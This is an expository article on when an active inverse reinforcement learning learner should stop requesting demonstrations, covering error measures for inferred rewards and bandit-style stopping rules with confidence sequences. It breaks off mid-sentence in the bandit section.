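# Deciding when enough demonstrations have been collected in inverse reinforcement learning

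## Learning a reward from demonstrations requested one at a time

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. The agent, called the expert, is usually a person. What is inferred is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, so that better behaviour receives a higher total. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) say the benefit of IRL is that the reward doesn't have to be specified by hand.

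Writing a reward function by hand is hard, even for a familiar task. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could specify the weights with any confidence. Engineers in that position tend to adjust a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right, whereas people teaching a teenager to drive demonstrate how to do it.

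But demonstrations also take an expert's time, so a learner that can ask for them one at a time needs a rule for when to stop. The rule should avoid unnecessary demonstrations without stopping the learner so early that the reward it returns may be wrong in ways that matter.

### The vocabulary, on a small grid

IRL researchers mostly work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), which describe an agent acting step by step in a world where outcomes can be random. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-by-six grid as an example. Each square is a state. Suppose the agent's actions are moving up, down, left or right. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Every move succeeds in this example, but in a larger grid that Abbeel and Ng used, a move failed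 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction.

Bajgar and colleagues give the goal square a reward of 100 and ordinary ground a reward of −1. Mud, water and lava have rewards of −20, −30 or −50, depending on the type. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and one corner is a "jail" with a negative reward that the agent can never leave. The learner knows the whole layout but not the rewards for mud, water and lava.

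A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), each multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 once for every step that precedes it, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A star, as in V\* and Q\*, marks the values under an optimal policy.

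The agent starts three squares below the goal, with γ = 0.9, and receives each reward on entering a square. The direct route crosses squares worth −50 and −30, so its return is −50 − 0.9 × 30 + 0.81 × 100 = 4. An optimal route goes left, stays on ordinary ground, takes seven moves and returns about 48.5. So V\* of the starting square and Q\* for "left" are both about 48.5, Q\* for "up" is 4, and the gap between the two actions is about 44.5.

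Planning finds a good policy from the dynamics and the reward, while IRL infers a reward from the dynamics and some observed behaviour. An observer who sees an optimal expert take the long route can infer that the penalties for the two bad squares, x and y, satisfy x + 0.9y of at least about 32.5. The observer can't tell whether x is 40 or 400, and some ambiguity of this kind remains even when the observer knows the expert's entire policy.

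### Where the problem came from

Russell (1998) introduced IRL in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, though control engineers already knew a closely related problem, inverse optimal control, which Kalman formulated in 1964. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They gave two algorithms for a policy known in full and a third for a policy seen only through sampled trajectories. Since many rewards fit, they chose one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. Abbeel and Ng set an easier goal than recovering the reward. Their learner may never find the expert's reward, but it finds a policy that does about as well as the expert under that reward. In all of this work the learner took whatever demonstrations it received. Lopes,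 Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to let the learner choose where to ask for demonstrations, which defines active IRL.

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, became interested in IRL because it seemed to offer a way to learn human preferences that nobody can write down. Russell later proposed that a beneficial machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information. Bajgar and colleagues present IRL with a probability distribution over rewards as one possible way to put those principles into practice. By 2022, the usual practice had shifted to reward models trained on people's stated preferences between outputs.

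In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse argues for IRL on the grounds that it needs no labels, which means far more data exist for it than for methods that depend on human ratings, and that some safety researchers have strategies built on a cooperative version of it. But he says the field should probably give up on IRL if small errors in the model of the person lead to large errors in the reward. His research questions include how much data a reward-learning method needs and whether its error can be bounded.

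### Asking, and stopping

Skalse's point about plentiful data concerns behaviour recorded in bulk, not demonstrations given on request. Bajgar and colleagues give two reasons to ration requested demonstrations. Each one takes up scarce human time, and many of the risky situations in which a system most needs to behave reliably may be rare in ordinary human behaviour. The second reason favours requesting demonstrations over relying on recordings, because a learner can ask for a demonstration on an icy bend instead of waiting for one to be recorded.

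How many demonstrations a learner saves by choosing its own queries depends on the problem. Lopes and colleagues measured the savings in simulation, averaging over 50 trials in each setting. On a 15 × 15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, a learner that chose its queries needed about a third as many samples to reach the same error as one that sampled states at random. On a 10 × 10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward, they saw no apparent advantage. In that setting, the learner can infer almost nothing about other squares from the expert's action in one, so choosing the square carefully helps little.

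All active methods share the same loop. The learner chooses a query, observes the demonstration, updates its estimate of the reward, and tests whether to continue. When it stops, it returns the estimate. The method for choosing queries is called the sampling rule, and the test is called the stopping rule.

Lopes and colleagues illustrate the loop with a toy problem. The states are 21 points from −1 to 1, the agent can step left or right, and the reward peaks at 0.15. From six opening demonstrations, three from each end, the learner can infer only that the peak lies somewhere in the wide middle. In the run they report, the learner then queried 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. An expert heading for the peak steps right from 0.1 and left from 0.2, which settles the best action in all 21 states. A fifth query would be pointless, as the plots make clear, but the algorithm has no stopping rule and its last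 step returns to the first.

Most active methods stop when the budget for the expert's time runs out, whatever the error is at that point. Bajgar and colleagues describe a loop that runs until it has used a budget of N demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* (2026, full title below) also sets the number of rounds beforehand.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) does include a test for when to stop. The user sets a target error ε and a failure probability δ. After every batch of observations, the algorithm re-estimates its remaining error and stops once the estimate is at most ε/4. The aim is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of queries or observations it needs before such a guarantee holds.

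One can also aim for a PAC guarantee without any loop, by working out a sufficient number of demonstrations in advance. Abbeel and Ng proved a result of this type. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state (in driving, whether the car has just hit another one might be a feature), with rewards no larger than 1. Then, to obtain a policy whose expected return is within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to observe m trajectories, where

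m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ).

Their own gridworld experiments had 64 features and γ = 0.99, so no return could exceed 100. With a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives roughly 100,000 trajectories for an error of 10 and about ten million for an error of 1.

Nothing in the formula depends on what the expert does. The number has to cover the least favourable case, and a learner that follows it collects just as much data when the answer was plain after twenty trajectories. An adaptive rule can take advantage of an easy problem, and this is the whole reason to want one. (The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng does contain a termination test, but it governs computation: the learner keeps generating candidate policies until they match the expert's data closely enough, and collects no new demonstrations while it does so.)

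### Four kinds of query

What the learner may ask for varies between papers, and the differences affect what a stopping rule has to keep track of.

Lopes and colleagues use the smallest request, in which the learner picks a state and the expert gives the action they would take there. On the grid, the expert is shown a square and says which way they would move. This works when a situation makes sense on its own, but less well for tasks like driving, where actions follow each other quickly. Bajgar and colleagues argue that a person would find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to annotate many unrelated snapshots.

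Their own learner therefore picks a start state and receives a whole trajectory, with a single action counting as a trajectory of length one. Each request can yield many actions, but the learner controls only the start state, and the expert's choices and the dynamics determine which states follow. The learner may find out a good deal about the penalty for lava from a trajectory that starts beside it, but it learns nothing from a trajectory that starts in the jail, however long, because no action there makes any difference.

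Both of these requests assume that the expert can be placed in, or at least asked about, any state the learner chooses. Lindner and colleagues drop this assumption and have the learner move through the environment, receiving the expert's advice about the states it visits. The learner also starts without knowing the dynamics and can learn them only by exploring. Most earlier theory had assumed a generative model, which lets the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state without going there.

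In their illustration, an agent stands where four paths lead to different objects, including a treasure and a carrot. The human might prefer the treasure but recommend a different path because the treasure is very hard to reach. The learner can easily misread this advice until it knows how hard each path is. It therefore has to estimate both the expert's policy and the dynamics, and its remaining error depends on both estimates.

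In the last arrangement, the learner changes the world in which the expert acts. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this idea, arguing that seeing the same state under different dynamics can be crucial for telling apart rewards that would otherwise look equally plausible. In the six-by-six grid, an expert who starts below the goal uses the safe corridor on the left as long as it is open, and so never has to choose between mud and water. If the learner walls off the corridor, the expert has to cross one or the other.

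In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner selects from a given set of dynamics. It goes through them in turn during a warm-up phase, when it has too little data to know which are informative, and then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that still matter and remain unclear. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the learner is also a player. It commits to a policy at the start of each episode and the expert plans around that policy, so each policy creates a new environment for the expert.

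### Two models of the expert

To get from behaviour to reward, the learner needs an assumption about how the expert's actions depend on the reward. Two assumptions dominate.

The first model assumes that the expert is perfectly optimal and only takes actions with the highest Q\*. Lindner and colleagues adopt this model, and Bajgar and colleagues say that all theoretical work on the sample complexity of IRL before their own did too. The assumption is strong, but it means that seeing the expert act once in a state is enough to know an optimal action there. A learner that only wants a good policy in a known environment can therefore stop once it has seen the expert act in every state.

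The second model allows mistakes but makes costly ones rare. A Boltzmann-rational expert in state s takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The coefficient β expresses how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the actions are random, and as β grows the expert approaches perfect optimality. Lopes and colleagues used the same formula in 2009, writing η for β.

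At the square below the goal, where the gap is 44.5, an expert with β = 0.1 goes left about 85 times for every time they step up into the bad terrain. The ratio is about 9 to 1 at β = 0.05 and only 1.6 to 1 at β = 0.01. A single demonstration here from an expert with β = 0.01 is weak evidence, so the learner would have to request more, perhaps many more, before ruling out "up" as the better move.

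An expert's mistakes carry information about the reward. A perfect expert who goes left shows only that left is best, whereas how often a Boltzmann-rational expert goes left also depends on how much better left is. Lopes and colleagues similarly point out that a demonstration with suboptimal actions gives the learner a ranking of the actions, which narrows the set of possible rewards more than the best action alone would.

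That extra information depends on knowing β, and Bajgar and colleagues assume the learner does, as is usual in this literature. Doubling every reward and halving β does not change the expert's behaviour, so a learner with the wrong β can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still get the size of every reward wrong.

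## What it means for a reward estimate to be within a target error

A stopping rule that guarantees an error of at most ε needs a definition of error. That error can't be defined as the difference between the estimated reward and the expert's true reward in each state, because even the expert's full policy is consistent with infinitely many rewards, and two of these can differ by as much as the allowed range of rewards permits.

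### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q\* by that number, so the best action in each state stays the best. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the best actions if episodes never end or all have the same length. But it can change them on the six-by-six grid, where reaching the goal ends the episode. Adding 20 to every reward there makes ordinary ground worth 19 a step, so an agent that wandered on it forever would collect 19 / (1 − 0.9) = 190, more than the 120 for stepping into the goal.

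Potential shaping is a less obvious change that preserves the ranking of policies. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s, then adds γ times the expected Φ of the next state, minus Φ(s), to the reward for each action in s. For example, if γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 on one square and 0 everywhere else, every move into that square earns an extra 9 and every move out of it loses 10. If the agent leaves one step after entering, the loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. In general, the return from s changes by −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, as long as Φ is 0 where episodes end. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even though individual rewards in the example change by up to 10.

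In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy has a return of zero and is optimal, including the expert's. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) points out that this makes it trivial to find one reward that explains the expert. A learner could return the zero reward without making any queries.

### The feasible reward set

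Theorists have mostly responded by trying to estimate the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. A short derivation gives a formula for the rewards in this set.

Most of the work described here uses episodes of exactly H steps with no discounting, and lets rewards, values and policies depend on the step h. For any policy,

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′),

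where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and V_{H+1} = 0 because nothing follows the last step. Take Q and V to be the expert's, and write A_h(s, a) for V_h(s) − Q_h(s, a), the return lost by taking a once and then following the expert. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when A is zero for the actions the expert takes and at least zero for all others. Replacing Q by V − A and rearranging gives

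r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − A_h(s, a) − Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′).

Conversely, for any choice of V, and any A that is non-negative at the actions the expert avoids and zero at the rest, the formula gives a reward under which the expert is optimal. At the last step, the expert's actions earn V_H(s) and no other action earns more, so the expert is optimal there. The same comparison then applies at each earlier step in turn, back to the first.

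Lindner and colleagues print this formula with a plus sign before the last term, which must be a slip. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) restate the same lemma with a minus sign in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as do Zhao and colleagues. A small example confirms that the plus sign is wrong. Suppose the expert takes an action that leads to a worthless state when another action leads to a state worth 1. With A = 0, the plus sign would make the other action's immediate reward higher by 1. The state it leads to is worth another 1, so the expert's choice would be worse by 2. The bound on reward error that Lindner and colleagues then state is the same with either sign.

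All three ambiguities show up in the formula. The V terms are potential shaping, with Φ = −V. Multiplying V and A by a constant rescales the reward, and setting both to zero gives the zero reward.

The formula also shows how little a policy determines about the reward. A grid of 36 squares with four actions in each has 144 rewards if every action in every square can have its own. If the expert always takes the same action in a square, 36 values of V and 108 values of A are unknown, as many unknowns as there are rewards. The policy shows only that the 108 values of A are not negative. The policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β also reveals the size of each gap, but the 36 values of V remain unknown. Learners usually deal with this by assuming some structure, such as a reward that depends only on the type of terrain.

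### Distance between sets

Metelli and colleagues measure the error of an estimated feasible set by its Hausdorff distance from the true one. For each reward in the true set, find the nearest reward in the estimated set, and note the largest of these distances. Then do the same starting from the estimated set, and take the larger of the two results:

max { sup over r in R of inf over r̂ in R̂ of d(r, r̂), sup over r̂ in R̂ of inf over r in R of d(r, r̂) }.

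Here R is the true set of rewards, R̂ is the estimated set, and sup and inf are the largest and smallest values, or the limits those values approach. The distance d(r, r̂) between two rewards is the largest difference between them over all states, actions and steps. Metelli and colleagues restrict rewards to the range from −1 to 1 because the set would otherwise be unbounded.

A small distance in this sense can still lead to a much larger loss in return. If two rewards differ by at most e at every step of an H-step task, the return of any one policy differs by at most eH between them. The estimate may overstate the return of the policy it ranks best by eH and understate the return of the truly best policy by eH, so a learner that follows the estimate can lose up to 2eH. With H = 100 and e = 0.01, that is a loss of 2 out of a largest possible return of 100. The target error for the reward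 therefore has to be smaller than the acceptable loss in return by a factor proportional to H.

In other cases the same distance is far too strict. Lindner and colleagues point out that a reward error in a state that is hard to reach has little effect on the policy. If no policy can reach the state, the error doesn't affect the return, however large it is. If every policy reaches the state at most once per episode, with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, then an error of 1 there lowers the learned policy's expected return by at most 0.0002 per episode. A stopping rule based on the largest reward error would still require more data about that state. Metelli and colleagues accept that such a target isn't viable for a learner that has to travel through the environment, and they leave open what should replace it.

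The Hausdorff distance provably behaves well when rewards are free to take any value in the range. A small error in the estimated dynamics then moves the feasible set only a little, and all that matters about the expert is which actions they ever take, however rarely. But this fails under restrictions that are common in practice, such as requiring the reward to depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to one state, "plus", with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to another, "minus", while the alternative action leads to each equally often. The expert's choice then implies that plus is worth at least as much as minus. If the learner's estimate of the probability falls slightly below one half, it concludes the opposite. For a true reward of 1 for plus and −1 for minus, the nearest reward in the estimated set gives both states 0, which is a distance of 1. The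 distance between the sets is therefore at least 1 for any estimate below one half, however close.

### Value lost by the learned policy

The alternative is to measure what the learner's policy would lose. For a true reward r and an estimate r̂, let L(r, r̂) be the loss from planning with r̂ and the estimated dynamics when r and the real dynamics determine the result. Lindner and colleagues compare action values in the starting state: L is the largest difference, over the first action, between Q under an optimal policy for r and Q under the policy planned from r̂. Their Definition 2 has two conditions, which must hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

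- for every r in the true set, the smallest L(r, r̂) over the estimated set is at most ε;
- for every r̂ in the estimated set, the smallest L(r, r̂) over the true set is at most ε.

When several policies are optimal, the first condition uses the worst of the optimal policies for r̂, while the second ranges over the optimal policies for r. They describe the first condition as a kind of "recall", because the estimated set has to cover every reward the expert might have, and the second as a kind of "precision", meant to keep the set from being larger than necessary.

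The zero reward makes the precision half hold trivially. Lindner and colleagues allow rewards from 0 up to some maximum, so the zero reward is in the true feasible set of every problem. Every policy has value 0 under this reward, so the loss L(0, r̂) is 0 for every r̂. The second condition therefore holds for any estimated set, even before the learner has observed anything. Removing the zero reward from the set wouldn't help, because dividing a feasible reward by 1,000 gives another feasible reward and divides the loss by 1,000.

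The recall half of Definition 2 passes the same test. It takes the true reward as given and lets the estimate be chosen, but choosing zero doesn't help because every policy is optimal for a zero reward and the condition counts the worst one. Without precision, however, a set containing every allowed reward satisfies recall, since for each true reward r it includes a reward that assigns the maximum to the actions of one optimal policy and zero to all others. Read as a requirement on sets alone, Definition 2 can therefore be met with no data. This is a fault in the definition, and it doesn't show that the algorithm returns poor rewards, since the algorithm decides when to stop from the width of its confidence intervals.

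Later authors criticise the definition on other grounds. Zhao and colleagues, who do note that the zero reward is always feasible, object that the definition takes too little account of the estimated dynamics, so that a learner can score perfectly while its set of rewards is far from the true one. Metelli and colleagues describe it as an easier target than theirs because it uses a reference pair of rewards where the Hausdorff distance takes the worst case. Neither of these descriptions mentions the zero reward. Metelli and colleagues also list a version of the Hausdorff distance in which d is the value lost by the learned policy. Their range of rewards includes zero as well, so one half of that version is empty for the same reason. (With their main choice of d, the largest difference between two rewards, the zero reward is close only to rewards that are themselves small, and the problem doesn't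 arise.)

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that fixes which rewards to compare, so the zero reward can no longer stand in for all the others. They put the same V and A into the formula twice, once with the true dynamics and expert policy and once with the estimated ones, and compare a policy's values under the two resulting rewards. They also prove a guarantee for planning with an estimate that is close to the true reward in this sense and never exceeds it. Because the estimate never exceeds the true reward, a policy's value under the true reward is at least as high as its value under the estimate.

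### Regret as a percentage

Any threshold on lost return still depends on the units of the reward. A loss of 2 may be trivial or disastrous, and the expert's behaviour doesn't settle which. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the regret of a policy π by the regret of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random:

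normalised regret = (V\* − V^π) / (V\* − V^random).

The result is 0 for an optimal policy, 1 for one that does as well as chance, and more than 1 for one that does worse. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the result, and neither does potential shaping, which shifts all three values by the same amount. A user can therefore ask for "at most 5%" without knowing what one unit of reward is worth.

But the percentage depends on how badly the random policy does, which may have little to do with the task. On the grid, the direct route returned 4 and the best route 48.5. If a random policy returns −50, taking the direct route gives a regret of 45%. If a much harsher jail penalty lowers the random policy's return to −400, the same mistake gives a regret of 10%, although neither route goes near the jail. A low percentage can therefore correspond to a serious loss when random behaviour is catastrophic.

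The formula is 0/0 when the reward is zero in every state. Trinh and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the vector of reward weights to have length 1, but in a task that never ends, the formula is also 0/0 when the reward is the same non-zero value in every state. This hardly matters in computation, because a continuous distribution over weights gives such a reward zero probability.

### Uncertainty about the reward

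A learner that keeps a posterior (a probability distribution over rewards, updated on the demonstrations) can also set a target for its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one reward has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

Entropy does not measure how much reward the agent could lose because of its uncertainty. If the penalty for a bad square is equally likely to be 40 or 400, the entropy is one bit, yet the agent should go around the square in either case. A posterior with 99% on one reward and 1% on another has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but if the policy chosen for the first would lose 1,000 under the second, the expected loss is 10. For continuous rewards, entropy also depends on the units. Halving the size of the reward unit adds one bit for each unknown reward.

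If the expert is perfectly optimal, no number of demonstrations can distinguish between rewards that make the expert's actions uniquely best. The posterior stays as spread out over those rewards as the prior was, so its entropy can't fall below a certain level. A stopping rule that waits for a lower entropy will never stop.

### Compatibility with the demonstrations

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, avoid comparing anything with the true reward. They score a candidate reward r by how far the expert falls short of optimal under it:

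C(r) = J\*(r) − J^E(r),

where J\* is the best expected return possible under r and J^E is the expert's. A higher score means a worse fit, so they call it "(non)compatibility". The feasible set consists of the rewards that score exactly 0. The idea comes from an earlier conference paper, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024).

They illustrate it with an expert who could have a muffin, a cake or a soup and takes the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0. Both are infeasible, so a learner that checks only whether a reward is feasible rejects both. But the first nearly explains the choice and scores 0.01, while the second scores 1.

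A small change in the expert's behavior can change the feasible set abruptly while changing a graded score only slightly. In another of their examples, the task lasts one step and starts in any of S states with equal probability. The first action earns the same reward θ in every state, and the second earns 0. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible, so a learner that must guarantee an accurate estimate of the feasible set has to ask about every state. The score of θ = 1 rises only from 0 to 1/S between these two cases, which is 0.001 with a thousand states.

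Lazzati and colleagues turn this into a yes-or-no question. The user supplies a reward and a threshold, and the algorithm reports whether the reward's score is below the threshold. The PAC guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated scores of all the rewards in question are simultaneously within ε of their true scores. When this holds, the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true scores lie within ε of the threshold.

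The zero reward scores 0, so it passes every such test. Multiplying the bad muffin reward by 0.01 lowers its score to 0.01, the same as the good reward's, so a threshold is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

A low score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lazzati and colleagues compare the reward 0.99, 1, 0 (for muffin, cake and soup) with 0.99, 0, 1. They consider it correct that both score 0.01, since watching someone eat a muffin doesn't show whether they prefer cake or soup. But suppose the expert's true values are 1 for the muffin, 0.9 for the cake and −1 for the soup. An agent that plans with the first reward serves cake and loses 0.1, while one that plans with the second serves soup and loses 2.

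Computing the score also requires the best possible return, which may be impossible to determine from recorded data. In a two-step example, the expert and everyone else in the data always take the same first action. The other action could lead either to the same next state or to one with a reward of 1. A particular reward scores 0 in one case and 1 in the other, and no amount of this data can show which case is true. For learners that can't explore, Lazzati and colleagues replace the score with its best and worst values over all the dynamics that fit the data.

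### Returning a single reward

A user wants one reward to plan with, but a guarantee about sets doesn't identify one. Under such a guarantee, each reward the expert might have is close to some reward in the estimated set, but the learner can't tell which one because it doesn't know the expert's reward. Even if the estimated set is identical to the set of rewards the expert might have, the learner could return the zero reward, which gives an agent no reason to avoid the jail.

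Lindner and colleagues' algorithm passes the estimated set to whatever IRL method the user prefers, and that method picks the reward to return. They write that their confidence width bounds the difference between any reward in the true set and any in the estimated set, but they prove only that each true reward has some estimated reward near it. The stronger claim cannot hold in general, because the width shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, while the true set always contains both the zero reward and the expert's own reward, which stay a fixed distance apart. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question how a guarantee about the set relates to a guarantee about one selected reward.

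There is a simple remedy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the learner knows the expert's policy and picks a reward for which A is strictly positive at every action the expert avoids, the expert's policy is the only optimal one and planning reproduces it. In a new environment, however, two rewards that both meet this condition can have different optimal policies. For example, an expert who always takes the safe corridor shows that the bad squares on the direct route carry a high total penalty, but not which square is worse. An agent needs to know which is worse if the corridor is walled off.

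Demonstrations under other dynamics can reduce this ambiguity. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), demonstrations from two experts with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to recover a reward that transfers to any dynamics, whereas one expert supports transfer only to small changes in dynamics. Without such data, someone has to choose a reward from the set.

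*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the ways of choosing into three groups. "Best-case" methods take any feasible reward, which may not be the right one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy that minimises the largest regret over the feasible set. "On-average" methods minimise the average regret under some weighting of the rewards.

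Suppose the agent has to cross either mud, with a known penalty of 45, or lava, whose penalty is 10, 10 or 100 under the three feasible rewards that remain. A best-case method that happens to pick a reward with a lava penalty of 10 sends the agent through the lava. A worst-case method sends it through the mud, where its regret is at most 35, compared with 55 for the lava. An on-average method with equal weights sends it through the lava, because the average penalty there is 40. The feasible set alone doesn't determine which method is right.

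Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because best-case methods are often too optimistic, while worst-case methods can be too cautious and are generally hard to compute. The average depends on how rewards are weighted, though. They prove that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some expert policies over others. An intuitive reason is that, under randomly chosen rewards, a move that keeps more options open is more likely to be the best one. Their alternative bounds the expert's values and A, the quantities that generate the feasible set, instead of bounding the reward directly. Every deterministic policy then gets equal weight.

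Averaging is easy because, for a given policy, return is linear in the reward. Minimising average regret therefore means planning with the average reward, as the figure of 40 for the lava suggests. With their weighting and an optimal expert, the average reward is, up to scale and a constant, 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visits. With a Boltzmann-rational expert whose policy covers all states, it is log(π(a | s) / max π(· | s)), where the maximum is over the actions in that state. If the model of the expert is right, planning with this reward in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward.

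In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli created a new environment by reversing the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The agent tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. This makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but if the expert was heading for something on the right, the same action now takes the agent away from it. The simulations illustrate this behaviour in small deterministic grids with the expert's policy known, and don't measure regret under a true reward. Lazzati and Metelli also don't assume that the expert's reward comes from their weighting, so the average regret they minimise isn't a bound on the regret the user will see.

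If the expert is optimal, the learner has the exact value of this average reward once it has seen every state the expert visits. A stopping rule could then certify an estimation error of zero while the regret in the new environment remained unknown.

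## How bandit algorithms decide when to stop sampling

Once the user has chosen a measure of error, the learner needs a test to determine, from random data, when the error is small enough. Researchers have developed such tests most fully for a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit.

A bandit is a set of K options, called arms after the levers on slot machines. Pulling an arm returns a random reward from that arm's own fixed distribution, whose mean the learner doesn't know. The model dates from the 1930s and came out of clinical trials. If each arm is a drug, a pull gives the drug to one patient, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A demonstration differs from a pull because it shows the expert's choice but not the reward it earned.

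In best-arm identification, the learner has to name the arm with the highest mean. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, describe a strategy as a sampling rule, a stopping rule and a rule for the final answer. In the fixed-confidence version, the user sets δ, and a strategy is called δ-PAC if it names the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the means are. The goal is to find a δ-PAC strategy that uses as few pulls as possible on average.

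In the fixed-budget version, the user sets the number of pulls, and the strategy is designed to minimize the chance of a wrong answer. It has no stopping rule, and its answer comes with no guarantee that the chance of error was 1% rather than 40%. Its theory is also less complete. *Open Problem* (2023) describes the number of pulls needed for fixed confidence as settled in the limit of small δ and asks for a fixed-budget counterpart. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) argues that the fixed-budget problem is no harder than the fixed-confidence one, up to logarithmic factors.

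Most bandit research instead aims to earn as much reward as possible while learning, so "regret" there means the reward lost during learning, not the loss from the final policy. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) cites a proof that sampling rules designed for this aim are poor at identifying the best arm. An efficient rule pulls each inferior arm only about log t times in t pulls, so evidence that the second-best arm is worse builds up very slowly.

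### Why repeated checks go wrong

Suppose a learner compares two arms by computing a 95% confidence interval for the difference between their means after every pair of pulls, and stops when the interval excludes zero. If the arms are equally good, the interval has a 5% chance of excluding zero at any one sample size chosen in advance. But the learner wrongly concludes that one arm is better if the interval excludes zero at any check, so each extra check raises the risk of error.

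Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied the size of this effect in 1969, including how likely a "significant" result is within the first 50 tests. In 1974, McPherson showed that ten checks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a level of 1.07% at each check brings it back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A simulation on the web page *Stopping rules* gives similar rates of 11% with three checks, 20% with a check after every tenth sample, and 32% with a check after every sample.

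McPherson's correction works for ten planned checks, but a learner that may run indefinitely can't set the number of checks in advance. If it keeps checking at any fixed significance level, it will eventually raise a false alarm. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n observations strays from its mean by nearly √(2 ln ln n) standard errors at infinitely many sample sizes. This quantity grows very slowly, but it eventually passes 1.96 and every other fixed cutoff.

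### Intervals that hold at every sample size

The simplest fix is to give each sample size n its own share of δ. The shares must shrink as n grows, because infinitely many equal shares would add up to infinity. The sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the interval at sample size n can have a failure probability of 6δ/(π²n²). The probability that at least one interval fails is then at most δ.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of n pulls misses the mean by w or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nw²). Setting this equal to the share for n gives an interval of plus or minus

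w_n = √( ln(π²n² / (3δ)) / (2n) ).

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that, unlike an ordinary interval, a confidence sequence has "for all t" inside the probability statement. A learner can therefore check the data any number of times and stop at any point.

Giving each number of pulls its own share of δ is wasteful, because an average that is far off after 1,000 pulls is usually still far off after 1,001, and the calculation counts these as separate failures. A betting argument gives tighter confidence sequences. Suppose a gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets against the claim that an arm's mean is θ. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the gambler's expected wealth is at most 1 no matter when they stop. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ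 is then at most δ. Statisticians call such a wealth process an e-process. After each pull, the confidence sequence includes every θ against which the gambler's wealth hasn't yet reached 1/δ.

One e-process that Park, Hwang and Park (2026) use in *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* becomes, for a single arm with average x̄ and noise of standard deviation σ,

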